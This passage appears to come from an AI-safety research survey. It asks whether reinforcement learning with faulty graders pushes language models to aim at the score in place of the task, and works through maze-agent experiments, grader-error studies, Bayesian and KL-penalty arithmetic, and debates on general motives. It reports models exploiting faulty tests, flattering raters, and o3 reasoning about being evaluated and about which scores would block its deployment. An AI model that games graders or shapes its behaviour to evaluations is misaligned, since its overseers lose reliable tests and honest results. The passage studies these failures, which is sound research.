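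One of their experiments shows how much those biases matter. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids. The researchers marked the cheese on one grid and the dish on six, which made the dish more prominent. When they marked the dish on only one grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even if the cheese and the dish were apart in only a small share of levels. Adding grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that pursued the dish, although it changed neither the rewards nor how often the two objects were apart. The 1% threshold for this game therefore partly reflects how the researchers displayed the dish.

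Similar biases appear when training doesn't distinguish the goals at all, as when the maze agent trained on yellow gems went for other yellow objects. Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, and found that shape usually guided the agents more than colour did. Most agents trained in two stages with different targets. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second target lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

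Errors in the training signal can also be common and do little harm. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one of these studies, a model trained with the reward reversed on 40% of the questions still reached 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. The model had no obvious way to tell which questions had reversed rewards, so aiming at the score would have gained it little.

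Predictable errors can be far more damaging. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes arithmetic experiments with graders that wrongly rewarded particular habits. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the grader accepted any response containing the word "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when it accepted any response opening with "Certainly". When the grader accepted a habit only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. The damage tracked the product of how much extra reward the habit earned and how often the model showed it at the start of training.

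The experiments also included graders that accepted answers close to the right one. The model did worse when the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that passed but put all of it on one side of the right answer. The grader made fewer errors at first, but those errors pushed the model in the same direction.

In Zhang's experiment, small models could exploit weak programming tests, but training didn't lead them to do so more. Zhang trained one copy of each model on the original tests, about three per task, and another on a separate set of about a hundred per task. In the main model, the weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new problems, the copy trained with more tests scored only 0.20 points higher.

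These results suggest that we need to know how often a model tries the better-scoring action, as well as how often it could benefit from doing so. Consider two task-aiming coding models, each with a gap of 0.003 from the three faulty tests. The first returns the wrong total once in 1,000 attempts. If training gives it eight attempts at each task, it has about a 2.4% chance of earning a reward from any of the faulty tests in one pass through the tasks, so the first such reward takes about 42 passes on average. The second returns the wrong total once in ten attempts, which gives it about a 92% chance of earning such a reward on the first pass.

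## How a small gap in score changes which motive wins

A coding model that aims to do the task, and so fails the three tests in 1,000 that are faulty, scores 0.003 below the best possible average. Whether training would correct that depends on how it turns differences in score into differences between models, which nobody can yet calculate exactly for a large network. Researchers therefore use simplified models of training, which give different answers about how small a gap can matter. If training works like Bayesian statistics, evidence against a worse-scoring motive builds up with every example. If developers penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, the pressure against that motive has a fixed limit, however long training lasts. If scores vary enough by chance, a small gap may have no reliable effect.

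### Evidence that builds up with every example

To compare two hypotheses, a Bayesian statistician takes the odds between them before seeing any data and multiplies by how much more probable one of them made the data. Next-token prediction fits this neatly. If we add up the losses, −log *p*, over a whole text, we get minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that text. So if one model's average loss is lower than another's by Δ, then after *n* tokens

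log odds after = log odds before + *n*Δ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior favours the worse-scoring model by 2^100 to 1, as it would if the better-scoring model took 100 more bits to describe and each extra bit halved the prior probability. The natural logarithm of 2^100 is about 69, so the prior advantage is about 69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With a gap of 0.0001 nats per token, the evidence cancels that advantage after about 690,000 tokens. Large language models train on trillions of tokens. Over 10 trillion, a gap of about seven trillionths of a nat per token would be enough to cancel it.

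In this account, the outcome depends on the number of distinguishing situations rather than their share of training. Adding 9,000 accurately tested tasks to the coding model's original 1,000 cuts the task-aiming model's gap from 0.02 to 0.002, but it also makes one pass through the tasks ten times as long, so *n*Δ is 20 in both cases. Under the tolerance theorem in the previous section, the share does matter, because the theorem fixes how large a gap can remain after training.

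### When a simpler but worse solution wins

The calculation so far compares two fixed models. A real network can implement the same behaviour with many different parameter settings, and a Bayesian learner gives a behaviour more weight if more settings produce it. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, takes account of this. Its central result concerns the free energy of a region of parameter settings, which is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight:

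F ≈ *n*L + λ log *n*

Here L is the loss of the best setting in the region, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how scarce nearly optimal settings are. The share of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε becomes small. The region with the lowest F has the most weight.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains λ with simple loss functions. If the loss is *w*², a setting is within ε of the best when *w* is within √ε of zero, so λ is 1/2. Each further parameter that has to take an exact value adds another 1/2. But if the loss is *a*²*b*², it is zero whenever either of the two parameters is zero, and λ stays at 1/2. If *a* and *b* both range from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.0001, about 5.6% of the possible settings are within ε of the best loss, compared with 0.008% if the loss were *a*² + *b*². In this theory, a simple solution is one that leaves many of its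 parameters free to vary.

Now compare a simpler solution with a more complex one that has a lower loss. The simpler one has more weight as long as

*n* / log *n* < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

As *n* grows, the left side eventually exceeds any fixed number, so the better solution wins. Until then, the worse one can win. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the hope of specifying good behaviour through training data. Even if only the intended behaviour has the lowest loss, a shortcut that needs fewer exact parameter values could have more weight for any realistic amount of data.

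Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a tiny network that has to compress six features into two dimensions and then recover them. One solution, which arranges five features as a pentagon and leaves out the sixth, has a λ of 7 and a loss of 0.06874. Another, which arranges all six as a hexagon, has a λ of 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. Dividing the difference in λ by the difference in loss gives 73, and *n*/log *n* reaches 73 at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues themselves predicted that the hexagon would take over at about 600, and when they sampled from the Bayesian distribution, it did so between 600 and 700. Terms that the short formula omits can matter when *n* is this small.

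In reinforcement learning, the gap in score replaces the difference in loss, and *n* is the number of attempts. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues proved a version of the formula for this case in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026). They then trained agents on a simplified form of Cheese in the Corner, placing the cheese at random in 60% of the mazes and in the top left corner in the rest. The agents first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the average estimates of λ for these three stages were 28, 126 and 329.

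In the middle stage, the agent pursued a proxy goal for a long stretch of training, even though doing so earned less reward. Elliott and colleagues point out that stopping there would have left an agent that heads for the corner. On their account, an ideal Bayesian learner may also head for the corner with that much data, so the shortfall need not come from a weak optimizer or too little computing power, the usual explanations. The last two estimates of λ differ by about 203, so a hypothetical gap of 0.01 would favour the better policy only after about 250,000 attempts, and a gap of 0.001 only after about 3 million.

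We can't easily apply this to the coding model because we don't know the λ of either motive. "Fix the bug as described" and "write what the tests will accept" are both short in English, but λ depends on how a network implements them. In the final stage of Elliott and colleagues' runs, the estimates of λ gradually fell while the policy barely changed.

### Where gradient descent may part from the Bayesian account

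A Bayesian learner weighs every parameter setting at once, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single setting a little at a time. Levine calls the relation between the two an open problem, but some evidence suggests that they behave alike. Elliott and colleagues' agents moved from simple policies to complex ones, as the formula predicts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a similar result for small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Those networks first approached a general solution with a lower λ, then settled on a memorised one with a higher λ and a lower loss.

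The tiny network provides evidence against a close match between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling. Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although that was the clearest switch in the Bayesian samples. They suggest that the two solutions may be too far apart or have a region of high loss between them. The switch might also be possible but very unlikely at any one step.

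Gradient descent can also be much slower than Bayesian updating when the better motive starts out rare. As a toy case, let a single number *x* control how often a model acts on the better-scoring of two motives, with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Then *x* is the log odds between the motives. Bayesian updating raises it by Δ per example. The gradient of the average reward with respect to *x* is

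*p*(1 − *p*)Δ

which is tiny when *p* is tiny. Suppose *p* starts at 1 in 1,000 and the gap is 0.02. Bayesian updating makes the motives equally likely after about 345 examples. Following the gradient with a step size of 1 takes about 50,000. A prior of 2^100 to 1 would delay Bayesian updating only moderately, but it would stop this procedure altogether. This is a numerical form of the point that training can't strengthen what a model never tries.

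Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because rewards have no natural unit. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the evidence in the Bayesian formula by ten. But GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group (*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, 2026), so the larger rewards would produce the same updates.

In the original maze experiments, agents still headed for the corner after training on 1.6 million mazes, about 16,000 of which had randomly placed cheese. Whether the formula predicts this depends on how much ignoring the cheese raised the loss in each of those 16,000 mazes. If it raised the loss by 0.5, the evidence for seeking the cheese would come to 8,000 nats. A difference in λ of 203, borrowed from the simplified game, would offset only about 2,900 nats with 1.6 million mazes, so the formula would wrongly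 predict that the agents learned to find the cheese. If it raised the loss by 0.1, the evidence would be 1,600 nats, and the formula would correctly predict the corner. Both values are invented, and either is plausible.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often want to keep a model close to what it was before reinforcement learning. One way is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximizes

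average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the model in training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the responses that the model in training gives. It is zero if the two models always give the same probabilities. The best possible model under this objective gives each response *y* a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β)

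where *r* is the reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. The objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence from this distribution, so it is highest when the model matches the distribution exactly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has the same result for whole sequences of actions.

Suppose the starting model responds to a task by acting on one of several motives, each with some weight. At the optimum, a motive's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the average of e^(*r*/β) over the responses it leads to. If β is 0.1 and one motive always scores 0.01 more than another, the odds of the first over the second rise by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1. With a gap of 0.5, the factor is e^5, or about 148.

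*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that this too is a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. But the evidence counts only once, because the number of examples doesn't appear in the formula. Once a model reaches the optimum, further training on the same tasks won't shift the odds. A motive that starts with 1,000 times the weight of its rival and always scores 0.01 less will still have about 900 times its rival's weight when training is complete.

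The formula has a different effect when a motive scores lower only on average. If two motives pass a test 50% and 51% of the time, the odds between them change by at most a factor of 1.02, however weak the penalty. With a very weak penalty, the optimum removes nearly all the failing responses and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions, whichever motive produced them. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model. A task-aiming model that sometimes makes mistakes would therefore keep most of its weight while losing its mistakes.

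A faulty test that only a wrong answer can pass puts the task-aiming motive at a much greater disadvantage. The formula applies to each task separately. On 980 of the 1,000 coding tasks, the task-aiming and loss-aiming models earn the same reward, so the odds stay the same. On the 20 faulty ones, the reward gap is always 1. With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds in favour of the loss-aiming behaviour by e^10, or about 22,000. If the starting model returned the wrong total once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal model would do so about 69% of the time. The rarity of these tasks makes no difference, because the penalty applies only where the model's behaviour changes.

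The resulting bundle of motives treats faulty tasks differently from sound ones. But suppose the network has to use one motive everywhere, and each motive affects everything the model writes, perhaps through different reasoning. Changing motive would then incur the penalty on all 1,000 tasks and gain reward on only 20, so the odds would shift by a factor of e^(0.02/0.1), or about 1.2. The same 20 faulty tests might transform the model's behaviour on those tasks or barely affect its motives, depending on whether the model can confine the change to the tasks where it earns reward.

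Research papers from 2025 and 2026 differed on whether to use the penalty. Dymetman notes that GRPO, as used for DeepSeek-R1, includes it, but that some researchers dropped it in 2025 as too restrictive for long reasoning. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) keeps the penalty to limit drift and stabilise training, and in November 2026 *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* still presented the penalised objective as standard. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) removes the penalty by setting β to zero. AI companies may handle the penalty differently when training their largest models.

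Even when developers use a penalty, it may be very weak. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a penalty coefficient of 0.001 for tasks with checkable answers and no penalty in its main results on other tasks. If we read that coefficient as β, a guaranteed score gap of 0.01 would multiply the odds in favor of the higher-scoring motive by about 22,000, so the penalty would do very little to protect the other motive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point.

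Without a penalty for departing from the starting model, the objective doesn't favour any mixture of perfectly scoring responses over another. Dymetman also gives an example in which the network can't represent the ideal distribution. There are five possible responses, three of them correct. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered model. Another is right 98% of the time but gives one response 88% of the probability. If the penalty is weak enough, the second candidate ranks higher, because its gain of five percentage points outweighs its large departure from the starting model.

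### Gaps too small to stand out from noise

Suppose two motives pass an ordinary task with probabilities of 0.500 and 0.501. Each result is either 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the average of *n* results has a typical error of 0.5/√*n*. That error is as small as the gap only when

*n* = (0.5 / 0.001)² = 250,000

Telling the two pass rates apart with confidence would take several times as many attempts.

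The same arithmetic applies to training updates, even though training doesn't run a statistical test before each one. Over *n* attempts, the push from a gap of 0.001 adds up to 0.001*n*, while the random pushes add up to about 0.5√*n*. After 10,000 attempts these are 10 and 50, so chance could easily have moved the model the wrong way. They become equal at 250,000 attempts, when each is 250. With a gap of 0.02, they become equal after 625 attempts.

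This assumes that the gap is spread thinly over all tasks. The same average gap is much easier to detect if it comes from one task in 1,000 on which one motive always passes and the other always fails. Any GRPO group on that task that contains answers from both motives gives a clear signal in favour of the one that passes.

GRPO's rescaling can also amplify a small gap in score. Suppose a reward model gives four candid reports 0.90 each and four slightly flattering ones 0.91. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four attempts had failed and four had passed. This happens only when the attempts are otherwise equally good. If their scores also vary by 0.2 for other reasons, flattery barely affects the advantages.

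Evolution has a similar limit, which the geneticist Tomoko Ohta described in 1973. Chance affects which members of a population leave offspring, so a slightly harmful mutation can spread by luck. Selection reliably removes a mutation only if its cost to reproduction, *s*, is larger than about

1 / N_e

where N_e is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much influence. With an effective size of 10,000, selection usually removes a mutation that costs 0.001, while one that costs 0.00001 spreads or disappears almost as if it were harmless. As a trait approaches perfection, the remaining improvements become smaller, until chance outweighs them and progress stops.

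Carlsmith also compares training with evolution. He thinks selection has left people with a good deal of slack, since we could have many more descendants than we do, and that much longer selection might produce creatures that pursue having descendants more actively. Judging by the threshold, more time alone would not be enough for selection to act on very small differences. A larger population would help, because chance matters less in it.

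In training, the closest counterpart to population size is probably the number of attempts behind each update. With a fixed step size, noise from each batch may keep even a very long run moving around the best setting without reaching it. Larger batches and smaller steps reduce this. The comparison isn't exact, because evolution depends on useful mutations appearing, while gradient descent calculates which small changes would help.

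### Pretraining compared with reinforcement learning

Carlsmith guesses that pretraining leaves less slack than reinforcement learning, but gives no figures. The table gives rough figures for how large a gap must be to overcome different obstacles, assuming 10 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1 million attempts in reinforcement learning. These sizes and the obstacles are invented for illustration, and the first two rows treat reward as if it were a log probability.

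| What protects the worse-scoring motive | Gap needed in pretraining (nats per token) | Gap needed in reinforcement learning (reward per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of 2^100 to 1 in its favour | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00007 |
| A λ that is lower by 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.014 |
| Noise, with a standard deviation of 1 nat per token or 0.5 per attempt | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0005 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable because their units differ, and one attempt may contain thousands of tokens. But the thresholds for pretraining are lower by factors ranging from more than a thousand to ten million. Pretraining also supplies the right answer at every token and doesn't keep the model close to a starting model. Carlsmith's guess therefore looks right, if slack means the size of the score gap that survives training.

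His suggestion that developers could reduce slack by training longer holds only in some of these models. With a hundred times as much data, the threshold set by a fixed prior would fall by a factor of 100, but the threshold set by noise would fall only by a factor of 10. The optimum under a fixed penalty would not change.

However, low slack in pretraining doesn't mean that pretraining favours a model that aims for low loss. The loss −log *p* is lowest on average when a network reports the true probabilities. If a word comes next 70% of the time, assigning it a probability of 0.7 results in an average loss of about 0.611, compared with 0.639 for a probability of 0.8. A model that only tries to predict the text accurately will report 0.7, and so will one that aims for low loss. The text already exists, so neither can improve its score by flattering anyone or hiding a mistake.

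A model that aimed at something other than minimizing the loss could score worse than one that aimed to minimize it. A model that aimed to state only true facts would do badly on text full of errors, and one that aimed to write well would mispredict typos. But a model that aimed to predict the text as it stands would learn the errors and typos too. A model that aimed to minimize the loss could beat that one only if predicting the text differed in some way from lowering the loss.

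Developers might create a gap in score by leaving some tokens out of the loss. A model that aims to minimize the loss could then ignore those tokens, if it knew which they were, and concentrate on the rest. But gradient descent would train any model to do much the same, because tokens outside the loss have no direct effect on the updates. A loss-aiming model might also choose more carefully which tokens to think hard about, but so might a model that wanted accurate predictions. And if thinking about the loss takes computation away from the text, the loss-aiming model could score slightly worse, which pretraining could easily correct.

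A motive can survive a larger gap under reinforcement learning, but imperfect graders also create larger gaps. With 20 faulty tests in 1,000, the task-aiming coding model's gap of 0.02 exceeds every threshold in the table's last column. With three faulty tests, its gap of 0.003 is still large enough to overcome the prior odds and the noise, but the model would survive if its λ were lower by 1,000. The candid model that loses 0.01 on every task by not flattering its raters would also survive if its λ were lower by 1,000.

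Pretraining can still affect the outcome, because it produces the model that reinforcement learning starts from. Under a penalty, each motive's final weight is proportional to its starting weight. In the toy case of gradient descent, a motive that starts out a thousand times rarer takes roughly a thousand times longer to become common. A loss-aiming motive that gained nothing from pretraining might start with very little weight, even if later graders would reward it.

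## Whether many tasks call for one general motive or a bundle of habits

A model that aims to do the task, with a few extra habits for satisfying faulty tests, can score as well as one that aims to minimize the loss. But it needs a habit for every kind of fault. When a critic called Ruthenis's original argument circular, Ruthenis turned to a version based on how many habits a network can hold.

### Too many situations to store

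A task with 40 independent yes-or-no features can take about 1.1 trillion forms, so even a network with a trillion parameters couldn't reserve one parameter for each form. But a single habit can cover many forms. Following the left wall, for example, works in many mazes. Ruthenis claims that sufficiently varied training will include situations that no stored habit handles well, where the model has to work out a new strategy as it goes to score well. Ruthenis calls whatever does this a heuristics generator, and thinks a system without one would not be generally intelligent.

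Training also shapes what the model uses this ability for. Suppose the racing boat that likes to circle in a lagoon looks for a faster route in one race and a more elegant way to circle in another. The faster route earns more reward, so the update strengthens both the boat's ability to find strategies and its tendency to use that ability for racing. The more elegant circles earn no extra reward. Ruthenis expects that after enough races, the boat will have a powerful general ability that it applies only to winning.

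Ruthenis also expects this aim to override the model's habits and to become more exact. A habit that used to help may do harm when the environment changes, so the model needs some way to suppress it. A slightly wrong aim does more harm as the model gets better at planning. A clumsy planner whose aim is close to winning will still win most of the time, but a skilled one will find plans that serve its aim and hurt its chances of winning the race. Ruthenis allows that the aim could be a fixed goal or could emerge from the way many drives interact.

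All this assumes that the model changes only in response to reward at the end of an attempt. The critic doubted that such training could produce a very capable system, because a learner that improves only when it happens to succeed learns too slowly. If the model can also learn from its progress toward goals it sets for itself, it might get better at circling too. Ruthenis conceded that the original argument hadn't considered such training.

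### A tool that can serve any goal

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned whether general abilities need a fixed goal to direct them. A system plays chess well because it has a routine for winning at chess, and an overall goal of making paperclips wouldn't supply that routine. Planning and proving theorems are general tools that a system can apply to many different goals. People use such tools in every part of their lives, yet their goals often change and no single goal directs everything they do.

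Humans are good evidence that general ability doesn't require a fixed overall goal, but weaker evidence about what gradient descent will produce, because people aren't trained on millions of graded tasks.

Ruthenis's critic applied the same idea to the heuristics generator, suggesting it might be a subroutine that accepts any subgoal the model gives it. In an unfamiliar place, a habit of finding out what actions are available could call the subroutine and store the strategy it returns, and the model would then carry on as before. The subroutine would not need to consider the model's final goal, just as thinking about the race doesn't help a boat designer engineer a faster hull and may be a distraction. Varied training would give the subroutine practice on many kinds of subgoals, and improving it would raise the reward whatever the model's final goal.

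Ruthenis agreed that a model could break a race down like this, but thought it would learn to choose its subgoals based on what would help it win. That leaves open where the model gets its first goal when it enters a new environment.

Another commenter suggested that a network could derive its goal from context. It might form the goal "win this game of Go" in one setting and "talk like a user of this forum" in another without representing reward, which would save space. The commenter did not consider this saving decisive, and added that the network might represent reward anyway as part of its knowledge of the world.

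In reply, Ruthenis asked what would generate the right goal in a game the model had never seen. Suppose a model trained on thousands of games meets an unfamiliar multiplayer shooting game. It explores, learns the rules, recognises that the game is zero-sum, and adopts a suitable strategy. If it reliably chooses goals that lead to winning, Ruthenis saw no meaningful difference between this and a general aim to win. The critic disagreed, because the model might only be recognising features that earlier training had rewarded. Such a model could choose the same goals during training as a model with a general aim to win, but different goals outside it.

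These two mechanisms would produce different behaviour in a race that the slowest boat wins. A model that has learned what to do in races would hurry, whereas one that aims to win would read the rules and go slowly. Training on many such races would favour the second model. But "win by whatever rules are in force" is a goal about the game rather than about reward. The task-aiming coding model's goal, "do what this user is asking for", is just as general. So even if limited capacity leads to a general motive, it doesn't determine which one.

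### Which motive gets more practice

Mallen and Shlegeris give a different reason to expect general motives, which is that training reinforces them more often. When a model enters a new training environment, it has no habit that fits. If it knows which actions would score well, a motive to score well will push it toward those actions, and the update will strengthen that motive. The same is true of a long-term goal that a good score would serve. A narrow habit gains strength only in the few situations where it applies. They compare this to how language models learn general patterns of language more than they memorise particular texts, because the same patterns recur in so many texts.

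The argument depends on the model knowing what will score well before it has a habit for the situation. Ruthenis's critic pointed out that a general wish to win doesn't tell an agent what winning involves in a strange environment, so it still has to experiment. A language model is often in a better position, because it may be able to read the tests or use what it learned in pretraining to guess how someone will grade an essay. If it can't do either, a general motive has no initial advantage over a narrow one.

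Mallen and Shlegeris also think it highly plausible that training won't be varied enough for this to matter. Developers might use only a handful of kinds of reward, such as test cases and one fixed reward model. A model could then earn the maximum reward with a separate motive for each kind.

### Ten thousand tasks and five graders

Suppose developers train a model on 10,000 tasks with five kinds of grader: test suites for code, answer checkers for mathematics, a reward model for essays, a checklist for research reports, and a program that inspects the files left after office work. Each kind scores 2,000 tasks and has one fault of its own, which affects 20 of them. On those 20, only an answer that exploits the fault earns a point.

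A purely task-aiming model misses 100 of the 10,000 points and averages 0.99. If it acquires five habits, one for each fault, it averages 1.00 and ties with a loss-aiming model. With 100,000 tasks and the same five graders, those five habits would still be enough, so the extra variety would give the model no further reason to aim at reward.

We can also ask which motive takes up less of the network's capacity. Say each habit costs *h*, and a general aim at reward costs *g* once, plus *k* for each fault to work out what the grader will accept. With *n* kinds of fault, the general aim is cheaper when

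*g* + *nk* < *nh*

which means that *n* must exceed *g*/(*h* − *k*), provided *h* is larger than *k*. Using invented costs of 100 for *g*, 30 for *h* and 5 for *k*, the threshold is 4. Five faults then favour the general aim, at a cost of 125 against 150 for the habits. If *k* is 15, the general aim costs 175, and it doesn't become cheaper until there are seven kinds of fault. If *k* is 30 or more, it never does.

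A reader of Mallen's January 2026 article on reward-seeking and similar motives raised essentially this difficulty. Seeking reward makes a policy simpler only if much of the rest of the policy follows from it. If all that follows is "I should do well on this evaluation", the motive replaces a very small part of the policy and may add more complexity than it removes. The reader thought "I should do well on evaluations" could easily be simpler than a reward-seeking motive. In the example, the network mostly has to learn to write code, prove theorems and use office software, and wanting a high score supplies none of those skills.

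Pretraining may make *k* small, because it already gives a language model a good deal of information about tests and raters. But the same information probably also reduces how much extra information each habit needs. A model that already represents how test suites work needs very little more to represent "return the value the test expects". So a small *k* doesn't show whether many tasks call for one general motive or a bundle of habits, and nobody has measured either quantity in a large model.

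A sixth kind of grader, a simulator that scores engineering designs, would add 2,000 tasks, 20 of which have a new fault. None of the five habits covers this fault, so the model with five habits would get 11,980 points out of 12,000, and its average would fall to about 0.998. A loss-aiming model that can spot the fault would still average 1.00.

Mallen and Shlegeris's argument applies most strongly here. Suppose the model mostly relies on its habits but thinks about its score in one attempt out of 20. With eight attempts at each of 20 faulty tasks, about eight of the 160 attempts in one pass will involve thinking about the score. If only those attempts exploit the fault, GRPO will strengthen whatever led to them, including the thought about the score but also the particular trick that worked.

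The trick may soon become a sixth habit. Once the model uses it in every attempt, the faulty tasks stop contributing to the updates and so stop reinforcing the general aim. Training pushes the model toward that aim only for a while after each new fault appears, so a run with few new faults may leave it with a collection of tricks and only a slight interest in the score.

There could be far more faults than graders, however. One test might require a wrong total, while another checks only that a program finishes quickly. A habit of returning expected values would help only with the first. A reward model might give higher scores to confident medical answers and to historical answers with long reference lists. Five kinds of grader could therefore require fifty habits, far above the threshold of seven in the example. There would also be fifty occasions for training to reinforce a general interest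 in the score.

A model that aims to minimize the loss can also have habits, as long as it detects when one of them will reduce its reward, so in ordinary tasks it might look just like a model with only a bundle of habits.

### Telling the graders apart

A model can keep a separate habit for each training objective only if it can tell which objective currently applies. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* (2026) considers what happens when developers alternate between objectives, as they often do after pretraining. If one disposition works well under all of them, the model should learn a single shared mechanism. If the objectives conflict but are easy to tell apart, it should learn separate specialists and a simple way to switch between them. If they conflict and the model can't tell them apart, each phase of training will partly overwrite the last.

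In the example above, code and essays look so different that switching would be easy. It would be harder if the same kind of essay were sometimes graded by a reward model that scores flattery highly and sometimes by a human who dislikes it. The model being trained would then have to rely on subtler clues or adopt a style that does fairly well with both. Easy switching also makes testing less informative, because a model may behave well under the conditions of an evaluation and quite differently elsewhere.

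One commenter doubted that a model would learn to switch if it finished training on one objective before starting the next. During each phase the current specialist would always be the right one to use, so nothing would teach the model to choose. To learn this, it would have to keep returning to earlier objectives.

The commenter also described related experiments with transformers trained on linear regression, where the network sees example points and has to predict another. Earlier work had found that networks trained on a small set of regression tasks learned those tasks, while networks trained on a larger set learned a general method that also worked on new ones. The commenter and colleagues then changed the set of tasks during training. Some networks learned the general method, and others kept replacing the tasks they had memorised with new ones, which was more likely when the tasks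 changed slowly.

These results support Ruthenis's premise that enough variety makes a network stop relying on memorised solutions, but they concern skills rather than motives. A network can learn a general way to fit lines without representing its loss, let alone trying to reduce it.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young's maze agents are a more direct test of how goals from one task carry over to another. Each training maze contained a goal object, such as a red cross, and the agent earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other move. Each agent trained on one goal for 3 million steps. Twelve agents stopped there, and the other 96 trained for another 3 million steps on a second goal, which in a few cases was the same object as the first.

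The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that had never appeared in training.

Nothing in this training required an agent to rank objects, because it had only ever seen one at a time. Yet the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

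probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the rest.

They then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method gives each agent ten numbers, roughly one for each colour and shape, and treats an object's value as the sum of its features' values. It simulates training on a goal by raising the values of that goal's features until their total reaches a set level. Some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another.

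If we ignore those complications and set the level at 4, training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent next trains on a black cross, that object starts with a value of 2 because the agent already values crosses. Black and cross share the remaining 2 equally, so the agent ends with red at 2, cross at 3 and black at 1. Black would have reached 2 if the agent had trained on the black cross alone, so the existing taste for crosses has partly blocked a taste for black. A red cross is now worth 5 and a black cross 4, so the agent would choose the red one about 73% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only black crosses.

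The full method used 57 fitted numbers to cover 298 agents, including 190 more whose training included some mazes with a second, unrewarded object. It predicted preferences better than a version that considered only the last stage of training. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so at least on average, what an agent had trained on mattered much more than the order.

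When two objects were present, these agents' preferences were consistent enough to look like a single goal, but a sum of separate attractions to colours and shapes predicted those preferences well. A consistent ranking in new situations is therefore weak evidence that a model has one general aim rather than a bundle of habits.

The experiment couldn't have shown whether variety produces a model that aims to minimize the loss. The agents saw only images of mazes and had no information about how they were scored. Their networks had 4.8 million parameters and no pretraining on text. They had at most two goals to learn, so they always had enough capacity to rely on habits. The researchers trained only one network per history and used a single design.

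If language models learn in a similar way, the blocking effect would matter most. For a model already motivated to do what users ask, the 9,900 tasks on which doing so earns full reward would add little motive to seek reward, so any new motive would have to come from the other 100.

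## What large models trained on many tasks have turned out to do

Unlike Brown and Young's maze agents, large language models have some information about how they are scored, because their pretraining data includes text about reinforcement learning. Many also write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can check it for reasoning about graders. Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

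None of the studies below varied only the number of kinds of training task. They show what extensive reinforcement learning did to particular models, but they can't separate the effect of task variety from that of longer training.

### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) measured how often o3's written reasoning contained metagaming during part of the reinforcement learning that improved its capabilities, before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean thinking about feedback or oversight outside the situation described in the prompt. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might consider what hidden tests will check.

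Metagaming became more common over this stretch of training, both in tests of the model's alignment and in hard engineering tasks. Remarks that the model might be in an alignment test, a narrower category, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in those tests, although the model hadn't trained on tasks of that kind. They stayed at zero in the engineering tasks, so the model hadn't simply learned to make them everywhere.

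Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. In a test where a model can avoid a penalty by falsifying a log, metagaming grew steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives mattered more. In another test, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased over training, but it didn't increase when they told the model that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

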